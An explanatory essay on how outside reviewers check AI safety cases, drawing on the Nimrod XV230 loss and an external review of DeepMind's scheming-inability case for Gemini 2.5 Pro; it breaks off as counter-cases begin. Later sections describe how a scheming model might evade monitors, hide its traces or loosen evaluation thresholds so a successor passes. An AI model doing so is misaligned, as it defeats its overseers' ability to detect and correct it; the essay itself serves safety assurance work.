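# External review of AI safety cases and deployment plans: how large and complex plans are checked

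## What a safety case contains and what an outside reviewer must judge

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and military aircraft for decades. More recently, developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of their day) have also begun to write them and to ask outsiders to check them. Outside reviewers start at a disadvantage because the developer built the system, holds the test results and usually decides how much of either the reviewers see.

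The definition of a safety case goes back to a UK Ministry of Defence standard. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four components. The scope specifies the system and the conditions under which the argument holds. The objectives define "safe enough". The arguments connect those objectives to smaller claims, and the evidence (test results, expert judgements, records) supports the claims. The developer has to explain why the results, taken together, mean that the risk is acceptable, so test results alone are not a safety case, and neither is a list of good practices the developer followed. The system counts as unsafe until the explanation convinces the reader.

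A deployment plan is the developer's account of where a model will run, who will have access, which safeguards will be in place and what staff must show before each step. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a plan in which models start in isolated research environments, then go to the company's own employees and then to outside users, with a safety review, or gate, before each move. The safety case is the company's argument that carrying out the plan is safe enough. If the company changes the plan, for instance by giving the model internet access, the old safety case no longer describes the planned deployment.

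Many developers also have a safety framework, a company-wide policy that typically lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one triggers. Following the framework is not enough to show that a particular model is safe. As Buhl and colleagues point out, the developer must still justify the framework itself, including the choice of thresholds.

### An invented example

Suppose a company wants 300 of its engineers to use a new coding model for six months. Under the plan, the model works on the company's own code inside a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. It may work for up to two hours before a person looks at the result. A second AI model, the monitor, reads every action. An engineer must approve each change before it enters the main codebase.

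The top claim of the safety case is that this use, under these safeguards and for these six months, poses no unacceptable risk of serious damage to the company's systems or anyone else's. Three sub-claims support it:

1. The model cannot reach any system outside the sandbox. The evidence is a report by security staff who spent two weeks trying to break out.
2. The monitor flags at least 95% of harmful actions in time for staff to stop them. The evidence is a test in which engineers planted 200 harmful actions in ordinary work and the monitor flagged 194, or 97%.
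3. An engineer reads every change before it enters the codebase. The evidence is a month of approval records from a trial.

The argument so far is what Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, call a positive argument, in which reasoning steps based on evidence and assumptions support a top claim. But the engineers wrote all 200 harmful actions themselves, and a model that set out to do damage might disguise it in ways that no engineer thought of. This is a defeater, a specific doubt that, if it stands, breaks or weakens a step in the argument. Here it challenges the step from the count of 194 to the second sub-claim, not the count itself.

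### Two notations

Even this small argument takes some effort to keep in mind when written as prose, so safety engineers usually draw such arguments as diagrams. Adelard, a safety consultancy, developed one notation for this, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE). Another, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) now sets out its rules. The two notations correspond closely.

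| Part of the example | In CAE | In GSN |
|---|---|---|
| "The monitor flags at least 95% of harmful actions" | Claim | Goal (rectangle) |
| "Argue over each barrier between the model and serious damage" | Argument | Strategy (parallelogram) |
| Report on the 200 planted actions | Evidence | Solution (circle) |
| The 300 engineers and the six months | Explanatory text in the claim | Context (its own symbol) |
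| "Nobody will retrain the model in that time" | Explanatory text in the claim | Assumption (oval marked A) |

In both notations the top claim is above its sub-claims, and the evidence is at the bottom. GSN forbids loops, so no goal can support itself, and an assumption attached to a goal applies to the whole argument beneath it. GSN can also show a defeater, with a dashed arrow from the doubt to the part of the argument it challenges and a cross over that part if the doubt holds. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns against aiming the arrow at sound evidence when the problem is how that evidence is used, which is the situation with the 194 flagged actions. Basic CAE has no separate element for a doubt, but Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) summarise as CAE "plus Theories and Defeaters", adds one.

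In either notation, a claim may rest directly on evidence. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* makes the argument element optional where the intended audience will find the step straightforward. A diagram in either notation shows the reader what the author asserts and where to challenge it, but not whether the argument is true.

### What the reviewer asks

The GSN standard sets out a review procedure that runs from the easiest checks to the hardest and stops if the argument fails a stage, because reviewers cannot usefully criticise one they do not yet understand.

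The reviewer must first find out what the developer claims. Reviewers report so much digging for the actual argument that the standard calls it "industrial archaeology". In the coding example, the phrase "unacceptable risk" needs a definition. Buhl and colleagues offer an illustrative threshold, a probability of one in ten million per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. That is precise, but no test of a coding model comes close to measuring it. They expect early AI safety cases to use proxies such as capability thresholds, so the reviewer must judge whether the proxy tracks the risk.

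The safety case next specifies which version of the model it covers, and with which tools, safeguards and users. If the engineers ran the 200-action test on last month's version, the result may not apply to the current version. A good scope statement also lists which changes the case would still cover and which would require a new case.

The scope also includes how long the argument holds, and a date alone may not be enough to define this. A sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and surrounding software, plus a limited amount of further training. It requires a new safety case once the model exceeds those allowances. For the coding model, the six-month period should end early if the company retrains it.

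Next the reviewer assumes that every sub-claim is true and asks whether the top claim follows. Here it may not, because an engineer can read a change, misunderstand it and approve it, and none of the three sub-claims covers that. The barriers may also depend on each other. If busy engineers closely read only the changes that the monitor has flagged, the third barrier fails whenever the second does, so the two are really one protection counted twice. The standard lists these problems as lack of coverage and hidden dependency.

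The reviewer audits the evidence only after that, checking whether each item exists, whether competent people produced it, and whether it is relevant to the claim above it. In the example, the sub-claim is that engineers read each change, but the trial records show only that they pressed a button to approve it. A reviewer with enough access can also repeat some of the developer's tests, though rarely all of them.

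The last and most open-ended question is what doubt remains. A reviewer can rebut a claim with contrary evidence, such as a log of an escape from the sandbox, or undercut the reasoning by pointing to a possible exception. For example, a driver going 80 miles per hour is breaking the speed limit, unless the road is private. Someone can always think of another possible exception, so the reviewer must judge which ones matter. Some risk will also remain even if the argument is sound. The reviewer can describe this residual risk but does not decide whether to accept it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes how safety-critical industries handle it. The developer documents what it did to reduce the risk, and a named risk owner decides whether to accept what is left or spend more on reducing it.

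### External review and independent assessment

In an external review, people outside the company check the developer's document. The review may be partial. Buhl and colleagues distinguish outsiders who supply a piece of evidence, those who answer a single question (for example, by rerunning one evaluation) and those who review the entire case.

In an independent assessment, the outsiders build their own argument about the risk. They would start by asking how a coding model could do serious harm in this company, and might notice that the build scripts it edits run with administrator rights on the server that ships software to customers. This is a risk pathway, a described sequence of events leading to serious harm. No sub-claim mentions it, so an external reviewer who works down the tree of sub-claims could miss it. An independent assessment requires more time and deeper access. The agreements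 OpenAI signed in November 2026 with four outside organisations are closer to this approach, because the evaluators receive model checkpoints, source code and training data for their own evaluations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

A counter-case is a structured argument by the reviewer that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a regulator could also receive a similar document, a "risk case", from a third party alongside the developer's safety case, to reduce confirmation bias. Feakins and colleagues object that safety engineers first proposed risk cases as a replacement for safety cases, and that authorities including the UK Ministry of Defence considered the method and rejected it. This objection weakens the appeal to precedent, but a second, opposing argument might still catch errors in AI safety cases,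 where confirmation bias is a serious worry.

### Size, horizon and complexity

Auditability is the extent to which a competent outsider can determine whether a plan's claims are true, given the time and access they have. The coding example is easy to audit because it is small. Real plans differ from it in three ways.

The size of a safety case is the amount of material in it, including claims, evidence, and supporting records. A case with three sub-claims can grow to have three hundred. Size alone is the easiest difficulty to handle, because a bigger team can divide the work as long as the parts can be judged separately.

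Horizon has two meanings that are easy to confuse. The plan horizon is how long the plan must hold before anyone reviews it again. If the company extends it from six months to three years, the safety case must cover models that do not exist yet. The task horizon is how long the AI system works without a human check. If it grows from two hours to two weeks, the engineer who reviews the work at the end gets a change too large to read properly in an afternoon. The monitor test would also be much less informative, because catching 200 single harmful actions is poor evidence that the monitor would catch damage spread across thousands of steps, each harmless on its own.

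Complexity is how much the parts of a plan depend on one another. In the example, retraining the model would call all three sub-claims into question because they share an assumption. A single test report may also support several claims, so an error in it would weaken all of them. If reviewers divide a tightly connected case among themselves, each can approve their own part and miss a failure caused by how the parts interact. Frontier models add to the complexity because they are opaque even to their developers and people use them for open-ended purposes. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, gives "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" as the reason safety cases for AI cannot easily be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The company treats full safety cases as an aspiration.

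### From nuclear plants to AI, and what changed on the way

The UK nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965. Until then, companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had mostly assured safety by complying with design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that such rules did not push companies to think through the safety of their own systems. The safety case made developers responsible for doing this. Other industries adopted it, and by 2014 about three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN).

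Buhl and colleagues argued in 2024 that safety cases suit frontier AI because the technology changes too fast for fixed rules and AI companies have most of the expertise. They expected the first AI safety cases to rest on inability, meaning that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm. That argument will stop holding as models improve, and developers will then have to argue that safeguards contain the model (as in the coding example), that the model reliably behaves well, or that assessments by other trusted AI systems support its safety. They considered none of these later arguments well established. They also conceded that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, though most practitioners believe they do.

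Feakins, Habli and Morgan come from the University of York, where GSN began, and they think AI developers have adopted the name without much of the method. Their main complaint is that developers start the safety argument too late. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout its design to reduce the chance of harm, and a bird-strike test is one step in a long argument. In AI, they say, the argument tends to begin once the model is finished, when the developer reports that it tested the model and found nothing alarming. The coding example has this flaw because its three sub-claims all describe barriers around a finished model, and none gives a reason to expect that training produced a model that will not try to get past them.

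This criticism is somewhat too broad. Buhl and colleagues recommend starting the safety case before training and updating it after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this recommendation but find it too brief. In a September 2026 post, OpenAI also called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, so at least one developer now accepts that the safety argument must cover training.

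A second criticism is that evidence is used in place of argument. In one published template, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no reasoning in between. Adelard's own rules permit a direct link where the step is straightforward, but the step from a set of test results to "no risk" is not, so the criticism holds for this example.

Feakins and colleagues also find the hazards loosely defined. Under one influential framework, a harm is catastrophic if it causes billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. This leaves unclear whether a model whose training objective differs from what its designers intended is a hazard from the start or only once someone can foresee damage on that scale, and who decides. Until the developer answers these questions, a reviewer cannot tell whether the list of hazards in a safety case is complete.

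Their alternative is a GSN argument about two hazards, a model that feigns good behaviour and a model that helps to make weapons of mass destruction, with separate branches for controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. It cites published research where a real case would cite results from a particular model, so it shows how a case could be structured but not whether any developer could supply the evidence. They also want developers to keep a hazard log, a running record of each hazard and what staff did about it, from the beginning of development. Without that work, they warn, a safety case can turn into "paper safety", an exercise that rubber-stamps a decision. An outside reviewer could also compare the log with the finished argument to find hazards that staff once worried about but the case no longer covers.

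## The Nimrod aircraft safety case, which was approved and was wrong

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan. All 14 people on board died, the largest loss of British service personnel in a single incident since the Falklands War. The Nimrod fleet had a safety case, completed in 2005, with an entry for the hazard that destroyed the aircraft. The customer and an independent adviser had both signed off the main part of the safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, then a senior British barrister, investigated the loss and in 2009 used the phrase "paper safety" to describe what safety cases had become in British military aviation.

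The UK government published his report as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In the summary of his findings, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a competent one would have prevented the accident.

### How the fire started

The Nimrod was a maritime reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner. Three design decisions made the fire possible. In about 1969, Hawker Siddeley fitted a cross-feed duct, which carried hot air from the engines through a compartment beside a fuel tank. In about 1979, British Aerospace added an extra air-conditioning system that drew on this duct, which kept it hot throughout a flight instead of only while the engines were starting. In about 1989, British Aerospace permanently fitted in-flight refuelling equipment.

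Haddon-Cave concluded that the fuel most likely came from a tank that overflowed through a relief valve during refuelling. In his account, the fuel ran back along the outside of the fuselage, seeped in again through joints and seals, collected in the compartment and ignited on the duct. He considered a leaking fuel coupling the second most likely source. BAE Systems, the successor to both manufacturers, responded that the cause "will never finally be determined" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*). Most of the wreckage disappeared, but British and American accident investigators confirmed the main conclusions of the RAF inquiry on which Haddon-Cave built.

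If the overflow account is right, every component worked as its designers intended, as the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* points out. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, called the loss "a pure technical failure", but the fault lay in how the parts were arranged. A safety case is meant to find hazards of this kind, which a mechanic looking for broken parts would miss.

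### Who wrote the safety case and who signed it

Regulations of September 2002 made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod safety case ran from 2001 to 2005, in three phases. BAE Systems carried out the first two for its customer, the Nimrod Integrated Project Team, which was the Ministry of Defence office responsible for keeping the fleet airworthy. The team carried out the third phase itself. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

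BAE Systems finished its part with 40% of the hazards still "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including some that carried both labels. For many hazards, the reports only vaguely recommended "further work". Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had completed the task and deliberately did not disclose how much remained.

The project team could have discovered this by reading the reports carefully, but it signed off the safety case without doing so. It had assigned a relatively junior person to manage the work, with too little supervision. QinetiQ sent someone to the critical handover meeting without an adequate briefing, and later signed off the case although its staff had not read any of the BAE Systems reports. QinetiQ never clarified its role, and the project team never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case.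 The approval therefore rested almost entirely on BAE Systems' account of its own work.

### Hazard H73

The file listed the danger of a catastrophic fire from the duct as Hazard H73. BAE Systems did not assess it properly and left it open and unclassified. A reader could tell from that status only that the hazard had been identified but not fully dealt with.

H73 then passed, with its analysis unfinished, to the project team, which had to decide how serious each outstanding risk was. The team classed it as "Tolerable", on grounds that Haddon-Cave considered manifestly inadequate. According to Army Technology, George Baber, the team's leader, later said that an explosion in the compartment had been graded "improbable" and that a higher grade would have led to further action.

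Anyone who looked further into the file would have found reassurance. The Military Aviation Authority lists several claims about the compartment and its surroundings that were false or far too optimistic:

| Claim in the safety case | The aircraft in service |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | The area had neither |
| The hot duct was in use only during engine start | It was routinely in use throughout flight |
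| Insulation kept the surface of the ducting cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps and was worn in places, and some ducting had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |

The claim about engine start was probably true of the aircraft before 1979. People who flew or repaired Nimrods could have corrected these errors without being specialists in safety arguments, but the operators at RAF Kinloss did not know that the original safety case existed. The complete version was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton. In November 2004, late in the work on the safety case, the air-conditioning duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

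A careful reader could have caught H73, because the file showed its status. That reader would still have missed the refuelling overflow, because the safety case did not identify that route, even though experience in service had already shown that fuel could escape from the valve and get back inside the aircraft. To find it, a reviewer would have had to start with the aircraft and its maintenance records, which is closer to an independent assessment than to a check of the developer's document.

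### Illegible documents and bad incentives

Haddon-Cave blamed the volume of paperwork, the outsourcing, the belief that the aircraft was already safe, and weak scrutiny. These causes need different remedies, since writing a safety case more clearly helps only if people intend to read it.

Length is the most obvious thing that makes safety cases hard to read. Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases in general were too long, used obscure language and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Diagrams do not necessarily help. In a 2008 article that Haddon-Cave recommended and the Military Aviation Authority summarises, Tim Kelly of the University of York warned that an author can draw a box claiming that all identified hazards "have been acceptably mitigated" and cite the hazard log as evidence. The box looks the same even if the log lists unresolved hazards, and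 two fifths of the Nimrod's hazards were still open.

Outsourcing made documents harder to follow and gave people a reason to make them longer. Haddon-Cave described consultants who might never have visited the aircraft they wrote about, and who produced long reports partly for "invoice justification" and partly for their "thud factor". The consultants tended to give the customer the conclusion it usually wanted, that the aircraft was safe. The ministry "outsourced its thinking", a phrase highlighted in Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

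The belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" worked like an incentive, because it removed the reason to look for problems. Everyone involved knew that the fleet had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as writing down what they already knew. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because when work on the safety case began in 2001, the fleet had flown with the permanent refuelling equipment for only about twelve of those years.

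Weak scrutiny had causes higher up in the ministry. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the Review, describes a logistics organisation whose overriding goal was to cut its output costs by 20% in five years. A former senior RAF officer told Haddon-Cave that by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget" to get ahead. The ministry abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF and allowed full airworthiness audits to lapse. In 1998 a review team had warned that the Nimrod force was trying to do as much as ever with far fewer people, and officials dismissed this as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Haddon-Cave accepted that the pressure partly explained the project team's failures but did not think it excused them.

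Incentives seem to have contributed more to the failure than the difficulty of reading the safety case. A reader could have worked out the proportion of hazards still open, but QinetiQ signed without reading it. Someone might have opened a twenty-page report, but nothing in Haddon-Cave's account of the handover suggests that the safety case went unread because of its length.

### The confirmation-bias objection

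Some critics think the safety case method itself encourages confirmation bias, because someone who has to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it is not. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems* (2018) traces this objection to a 2011 paper by Nancy Leveson, the MIT safety researcher who wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016). Andrew Rae, summarising her view on a mailing list for safety engineers, added that the regulator can become biased too, by adopting the mindset of the people who present the evidence when it should act as their adversary.

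Haddon-Cave similarly called safety cases "self-fulfilling" because the people writing them argued that an aircraft was safe without examining why its hazards might make it unsafe. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* cites the Nimrod as an example of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and spend little time making it safe.

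Confirmation bias explains the mistakes of the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case better than those of its reviewers. The writers were convinced that the aircraft was safe, and they claimed it had fire protection that did not exist. QinetiQ's failure as a reviewer was more basic, because it had not read the reports and so had not weighed the evidence in them.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, safety researchers who support safety cases, accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. They reject other criticisms as resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only ever write a safety case at the end of development. That is a fair defence of the method, but it does not cover old equipment such as the Nimrod. Work on the Nimrod safety case began three decades after the aircraft entered service, when a finding that the layout was dangerous would have meant expensive changes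 or limits on flying. Kelly calls the result an "apologetic" safety case, in which the author makes the best of whatever evidence is available.

Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld doubts that confirmation bias is peculiar to safety cases. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), he asked why, if the bias is such a big problem, the engineers who approve designs in civil aerospace do not suffer from it "in spades". In a later thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, he wrote that he knew companies which put forward the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems, and that he saw no systematic bias in the assessors. This is one experienced practitioner's impression, but critics of safety cases have not measured the effect either. They would need to compare the errors that assessors miss under each system, which cannot be done from a single failure such as the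 Nimrod.

A message in the same thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, describes reviewers who accept a safety case because it is long and because honest, dedicated people worked hard on it. That description fits the Nimrod's approval better than "confirmation bias" does. Kelly's answer to this sort of deference was that a safety-case regime needs people skilled at challenging arguments as well as people skilled at writing them. One way to force such a challenge is to require a reviewer to write a counter-case.

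### Shorter safety cases

Haddon-Cave proposed that the ministry keep safety cases but bring them back in-house, make them more focused and proportionate, and rename them "Risk Cases" to turn attention to what could go wrong. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists his six principles, which spell SHAPED: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. He also called for an independent airworthiness authority. In December 2009, ministers agreed to create one, according to UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009).

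The name "Risk Case" did not last, and practice was slow to change. The Military Aviation Authority found that safety cases were still too often stores of evidence with no coherent argument connecting the evidence to a claim, so it commissioned research, which was completed in 2016. The Authority's manual now separates the safety case from the safety case report, a concise account of the argument at a particular time. Managers can therefore read a short document while the full records are kept.

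A short safety case that covers only the main risks can miss a serious one, because its author must already know which risks are the main ones. The project team had classed H73, the fatal hazard, as tolerable, so a shorter case that relied on the team's judgement could have left it out.

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation uses a rule that deals with this more directly. It expects a safety case to be "balanced", meaning that the author explains uncertainties and weaknesses openly, for example in the summary or main conclusions. Under that rule, BAE Systems would have had to put the open and unclassified hazards where even a hurried reader would see them. The regulator still uses safety cases, and it encourages its inspectors to read the Review's chapters on how the Nimrod safety case went wrong.

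## Google DeepMind's scheming safety case, reviewed by six outsiders

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, which included a safety case for the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model. They argued that the model was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) describes how six outsiders spent three months checking that argument. Unlike QinetiQ with the Nimrod, they examined every element of it. They worked from published documents, though DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review started and had a chance to comment on a draft.

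### The argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

The DeepMind researchers did not try to show that the model had good intentions. They assumed that it might be misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with those of its developers, and argued that it would still lack the ability to do severe harm. Their argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm where DeepMind uses it, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
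2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of its circumstances, such as how its developers run and monitor it, and its ability to use that knowledge and seek out more. The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so a critic has to dispute one of them.

To support the first premise, the researchers described three ways a scheming model could do harm inside an AI company: sabotaging code, sabotaging research and steering people towards bad decisions. They cited earlier writers on AI risk to support the claim that doing such harm would require situational awareness. They also argued that the model would need stealth. Ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, they reasoned, so a model under similar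 oversight would need similar skill.

The researchers checked the second premise with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model had to take a subversive action and then remove the traces. In another, it had to phrase prohibited content so that an automated monitor would miss it. The situational awareness tests mostly checked whether the model would realise that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. The researchers concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than humans on the stealth tests and failed the situational awareness tests.

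DeepMind only has to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks one of the two abilities, stealth or situational awareness, which leaves a margin for error. If the stealth tests turned out to be worthless, the tests of situational awareness could still support the conclusion. But this margin depends on the first premise, that a model needs both abilities to do severe harm. If one were enough, DeepMind would have to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked both.

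### How Assurance 2.0 works

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a stricter form of Claims-Arguments-Evidence. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposed it partly because the sub-claims in many safety cases only suggest the claim above them, when they should guarantee it. Suppose a developer argues that a model cannot cause severe harm because it cannot sabotage code, research or decisions. This argument has a gap unless those are the only routes to severe harm. Assurance 2.0 requires the developer to state in a separate "side claim" that there are no other routes, and to support that claim with evidence, so reviewers can easily see what to challenge.

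Authors may use only five kinds of step: splitting a claim into parts, making a vague claim precise, replacing a claim about one thing with a claim about another, calculating a result, and attaching evidence. When a step relies on a general method, such as statistical testing, they write up the method separately as a "theory", which reviewers can check once and other safety cases can reuse.

Evidence has to do more than fit the claim, because it might fit the opposite claim equally well. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby describe takes the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, subtracts its probability if the claim is false, and divides the difference by the sum of the two. Suppose a model fails a test of covering its tracks. A model without stealth might fail 90% of the time. A stealthy model might still fail 60% of the time, because it is bad at long tasks or is hiding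 its ability. The measure then comes to 0.3 divided by 1.5, or 0.2, which is weak support for the claim that the model lacks stealth. If a stealthy model would fail only 10% of the time, the measure rises to 0.8. (These probabilities are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer ratings such as "low" and "high" to numbers.)

Whoever writes a safety case must also search for defeaters, which are doubts about its argument, and record what they did about each one. They may leave a doubt unresolved if they have examined it and are confident that it would not change the decision. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), an earlier application of the method to AI, adds a category for doubts about the outside world, which the developer does not control.

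Assurance 2.0 does not produce a single score for confidence in a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* that no one measurement can express it. Their 2020 paper does give a rule for the simplest situation, in which every step is deductive and the claims are independent. Confidence in the top claim is then the product of the confidence in each claim that rests on evidence. With 20 such claims at 95% each, that product is about 36%, so a larger safety case needs stronger support for each part.

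A safety case for a language model was always likely to fall short under this method. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), which deals mainly with conventional systems such as flight controls, requires "near-complete understanding" of how a system works, and nobody understands a large language model that well. The specific gaps the reviewers found in DeepMind's case are therefore more informative than the fact that it fell short.

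### First reading, scope and system model

The six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total. This allowed time for only one round of challenge, without the replies and revised drafts that the reviewers recommend. They first read the paper separately and wrote down their doubts, so that they wouldn't influence one another's first impressions. Together, these initial notes already covered many of the problems that appear in the final review, and all the reviewers could see that the case was incomplete.

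The reviewers then tried to establish what DeepMind claimed and for what purpose. The model card, a public summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro, cites the safety case. But DeepMind's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory, and the reviewers could not tell whether anyone had relied on the case when deciding to deploy the model. They listed 14 possible purposes, including supporting that decision and heading off regulation.

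DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the paper. In a separate publication, its researchers described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers needed a definition they could apply, so they defined severe harm as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

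It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant use within Google DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and a large cloud business. A faulty change to one of those products could affect billions of people, so wider use would need much stronger evidence.

The top claim in the paper's diagram did not match the text either. The claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", which covers accidents and misuse as well as scheming, but the text mostly discusses scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind chose the broad wording deliberately, assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If so, the safety case depends heavily on the people and software monitoring the model, even though DeepMind presents it as an argument about what the model cannot do.

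DeepMind also did not supply a system model, which describes the parts of the deployed system and how they interact. The reviewers built one with eleven components, including the people who set tasks and approve results, the software that assembles prompts, a memory store, access to tools, monitors, logs and the language model. According to the reviewers, DeepMind's tests examined only the language model.

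This matters because the other components can supply what the model lacks. A model that could not work out where it was running could learn this from internal documents that the software put in its prompt. Memory could let it build up knowledge over many sessions, while most of the tests lasted only one. The software could also chain file reads and configuration changes that each look harmless to a monitor, so the system might escape notice even if the model was not good at hiding its actions.

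### Routes to harm that need less stealth

The reviewers worked out their own risk pathways instead of relying on DeepMind's account of how harm could happen. In one, a misaligned model helps maintain the software that tests new models and slightly loosens a scoring threshold. Months later, a more capable successor passes a test it should have failed. The reviewers thought this would probably require situational awareness but not exceptional stealth, because people cannot closely check large volumes of AI-written code.

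Another pathway involves no bad intent. An engineer gives a coding assistant access to systems close to live services, and it changes some server settings. A colleague approves the change because the explanation sounds plausible and the automated checks pass. Under ordinary load, the new settings bring down Google Cloud for payment processors, airlines and hospitals. The model needs to be able to write code, but it doesn't need stealth or situational awareness.

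The server accident counts against DeepMind's broad claim but not against a claim limited to scheming. The loosened threshold is a more serious challenge because it involves a scheming model and directly concerns the first premise. The reviewers judged its plausibility to be low to moderate and rising, but they did not test whether a model could get such a change past Google's engineers.

### Twenty defeaters, half of them DeepMind's own

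Two reviewers checked the logic, each taking one branch of the argument, and then criticised each other's work. The published list has 20 defeaters, 10 of which are marked as doubts that DeepMind had already raised. DeepMind had acknowledged, for example, that a model might act too fast for human overseers, that commercial pressure might weaken oversight, and that the tests might be too specific to predict behaviour elsewhere.

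The reviewers also found that DeepMind's sources did not support its claim of expert consensus that severe harm requires at least basic situational awareness. The sources supported only the weaker claim that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. One of the cited papers also discusses alignment failures that don't require situational awareness.

The premise about human oversight had even less support. DeepMind's diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" as evidence that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples, only a short paragraph comparing models with employees. They also found nothing on how quickly overseers could intervene, who could shut the model down, or how well people can review large amounts of AI-written work.

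The number of defeaters, or doubts about the argument, is a poor measure of how bad a safety case is. DeepMind's openness about its own doubts made its list longer. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposal to report the number of resolved defeaters alongside the total, but a case with only two defeaters, both resolved, would then look perfect even if its reviewers had barely examined it.

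### How strongly the tests supported the claims

The reviewers weighed the evidence by asking whether each set of results was more likely if DeepMind's claim was true than if it was false. They did not assign numerical probabilities because these would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. Their ratings ranged from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

| What DeepMind needed to show | Stealth | Situational awareness |
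|---|---|---|
| The tests measure the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
| The model performs poorly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability in actual use | Weak | Weak |

The stealth result rests mainly on two of the five tests, the ones on covering tracks and evading a monitor. A very stealthy model should have done better on both. A third test required long-term strategy, so a model could fail it by planning badly. The situational awareness results covered less than they appeared to, because nine of the eleven tests depended on changing a configuration file. A model might fail all nine because it gives up easily or uses tools badly.

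The ratings involved a good deal of judgement, and the review is not entirely consistent. The reviewers treat the remaining two stealth tests as weak evidence about stealth in one appendix, but as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim in another. DeepMind had released its tests publicly, so the reviewers could also have gathered new evidence by rerunning them, but the steps they list do not include this.

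### Three counter-cases

The reviewers then wrote three counter-cases, none of which tries to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause severe harm.

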